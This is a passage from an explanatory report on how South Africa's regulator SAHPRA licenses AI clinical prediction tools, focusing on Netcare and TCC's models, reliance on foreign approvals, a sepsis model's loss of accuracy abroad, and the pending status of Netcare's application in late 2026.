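A change plan wouldn't cover the models that Netcare and TCC are developing to predict kidney failure, the need for a ventilator and return to critical care. MD08's example of such a plan requires a new submission for new clinical uses. Each model predicts a different outcome and could fail in a different way. The model for return to critical care, for instance, might falsely reassure a doctor who is deciding whether to move a patient to a general ward.

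The paperwork in South Africa could still be light. If Netcare had a licence that covered class C, it could add each new class C model by notification. From June 2027, a notification will also require Netcare's own ISO 13485 certificate or proof that it is getting one, so a model that is ready in early 2027 would avoid that requirement.

The harder requirement is foreign approval, and each class C or D model would need its own. *SAHPRA may soon call up medical devices for registration*, an article by the law firm Deneys, points out that this forces South African companies to register their devices overseas before they can sell them at home. Even models built on South African patients' data for use in South African hospitals would first need European or other foreign approval. TCC is well placed to arrange this from Hamburg, which may be one reason for Netcare to act as distributor and leave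 manufacturing to TCC. If Netcare became the legal manufacturer of a model, it would need a manufacturer's licence, and SAHPRA doesn't convert one type of licence into another.

### Does licensing leave a gap?

The health news service Spotlight first published Tomlinson's *SAHPRA moves to regulate medical devices* in October 2025. In it, Kirsten de Klerk of SA Diabetes Advocacy says many people assume that any device on sale has passed a proper test. She had heard from diabetics whose glucose monitors were so inaccurate that their lives were in danger. Tomlinson concludes that companies may sell devices in South Africa without an independent regulator confirming that they are safe and work as claimed.

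That is slightly overstated for classes C and D, where an applicant needs a foreign approval, but it describes class B well. Patients also can't tell from a licence which kind of device is at the bedside.

Dimakatso Mathibe, who heads SAHPRA's device unit, told Spotlight that South Africa uses more than 200,000 medical devices and that more than 2,500 companies have active licences. Partly because of these numbers, SAHPRA plans to phase in registration, probably by risk class, and to leave much of the testing to others. Accredited bodies would assess devices that no recognised authority has approved, and SAHPRA would draw on foreign assessments for the rest. The final version of SAHPRA's *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline* (2026) is dated 25 February and covers both licensing and future registration.

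This approach is a reasonable way for a regulator with limited staff to regulate syringes and heart valves, which work much the same in different countries, but it suits algorithms less well. The sepsis model that Do and colleagues took from America to Berlin lost much of its accuracy even though its code was unchanged, so a check that the product was the same would have passed it.

SAHPRA seems aware of this. In MD08 it reserves the right to ask for more evidence of local suitability even when another authority has approved a device, and it can inspect an AI product in use, demand corrections or withdraw the authorisation. How often it does so for software isn't public. The unusual risk in Netcare's case is that a reviewer could accept both a European certificate and the South African evidence without asking whether they concern the same software. The certificate would probably rest on evidence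 about TCC's European product, while the South African evidence comes from software that may be different.

### The state of the application in December 2026

No decision on Netcare's application was public by early December 2026. ITWeb reported on 6 August that Netcare had submitted it, so a review within SAHPRA's stated eight weeks would have ended by about 1 October.

SAHPRA may have had questions about the risk class or the European certificate, which would be unsurprising for an AI product. Netcare may have submitted later than ITWeb reported. Or SAHPRA may have granted the licence without anyone announcing it. SAHPRA has thousands of licence holders and little reason to publicise each licence, and Netcare might prefer to wait until the tool is more widely used before announcing it.

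Anyone can search SAHPRA's online register for the licence by company name. But finding Netcare there wouldn't prove that the algorithm is licensed, because the group may already have had a licence for other devices. The date of issue and the risk classes would help to identify the licence, but only the device list would show whether it covers the algorithm.
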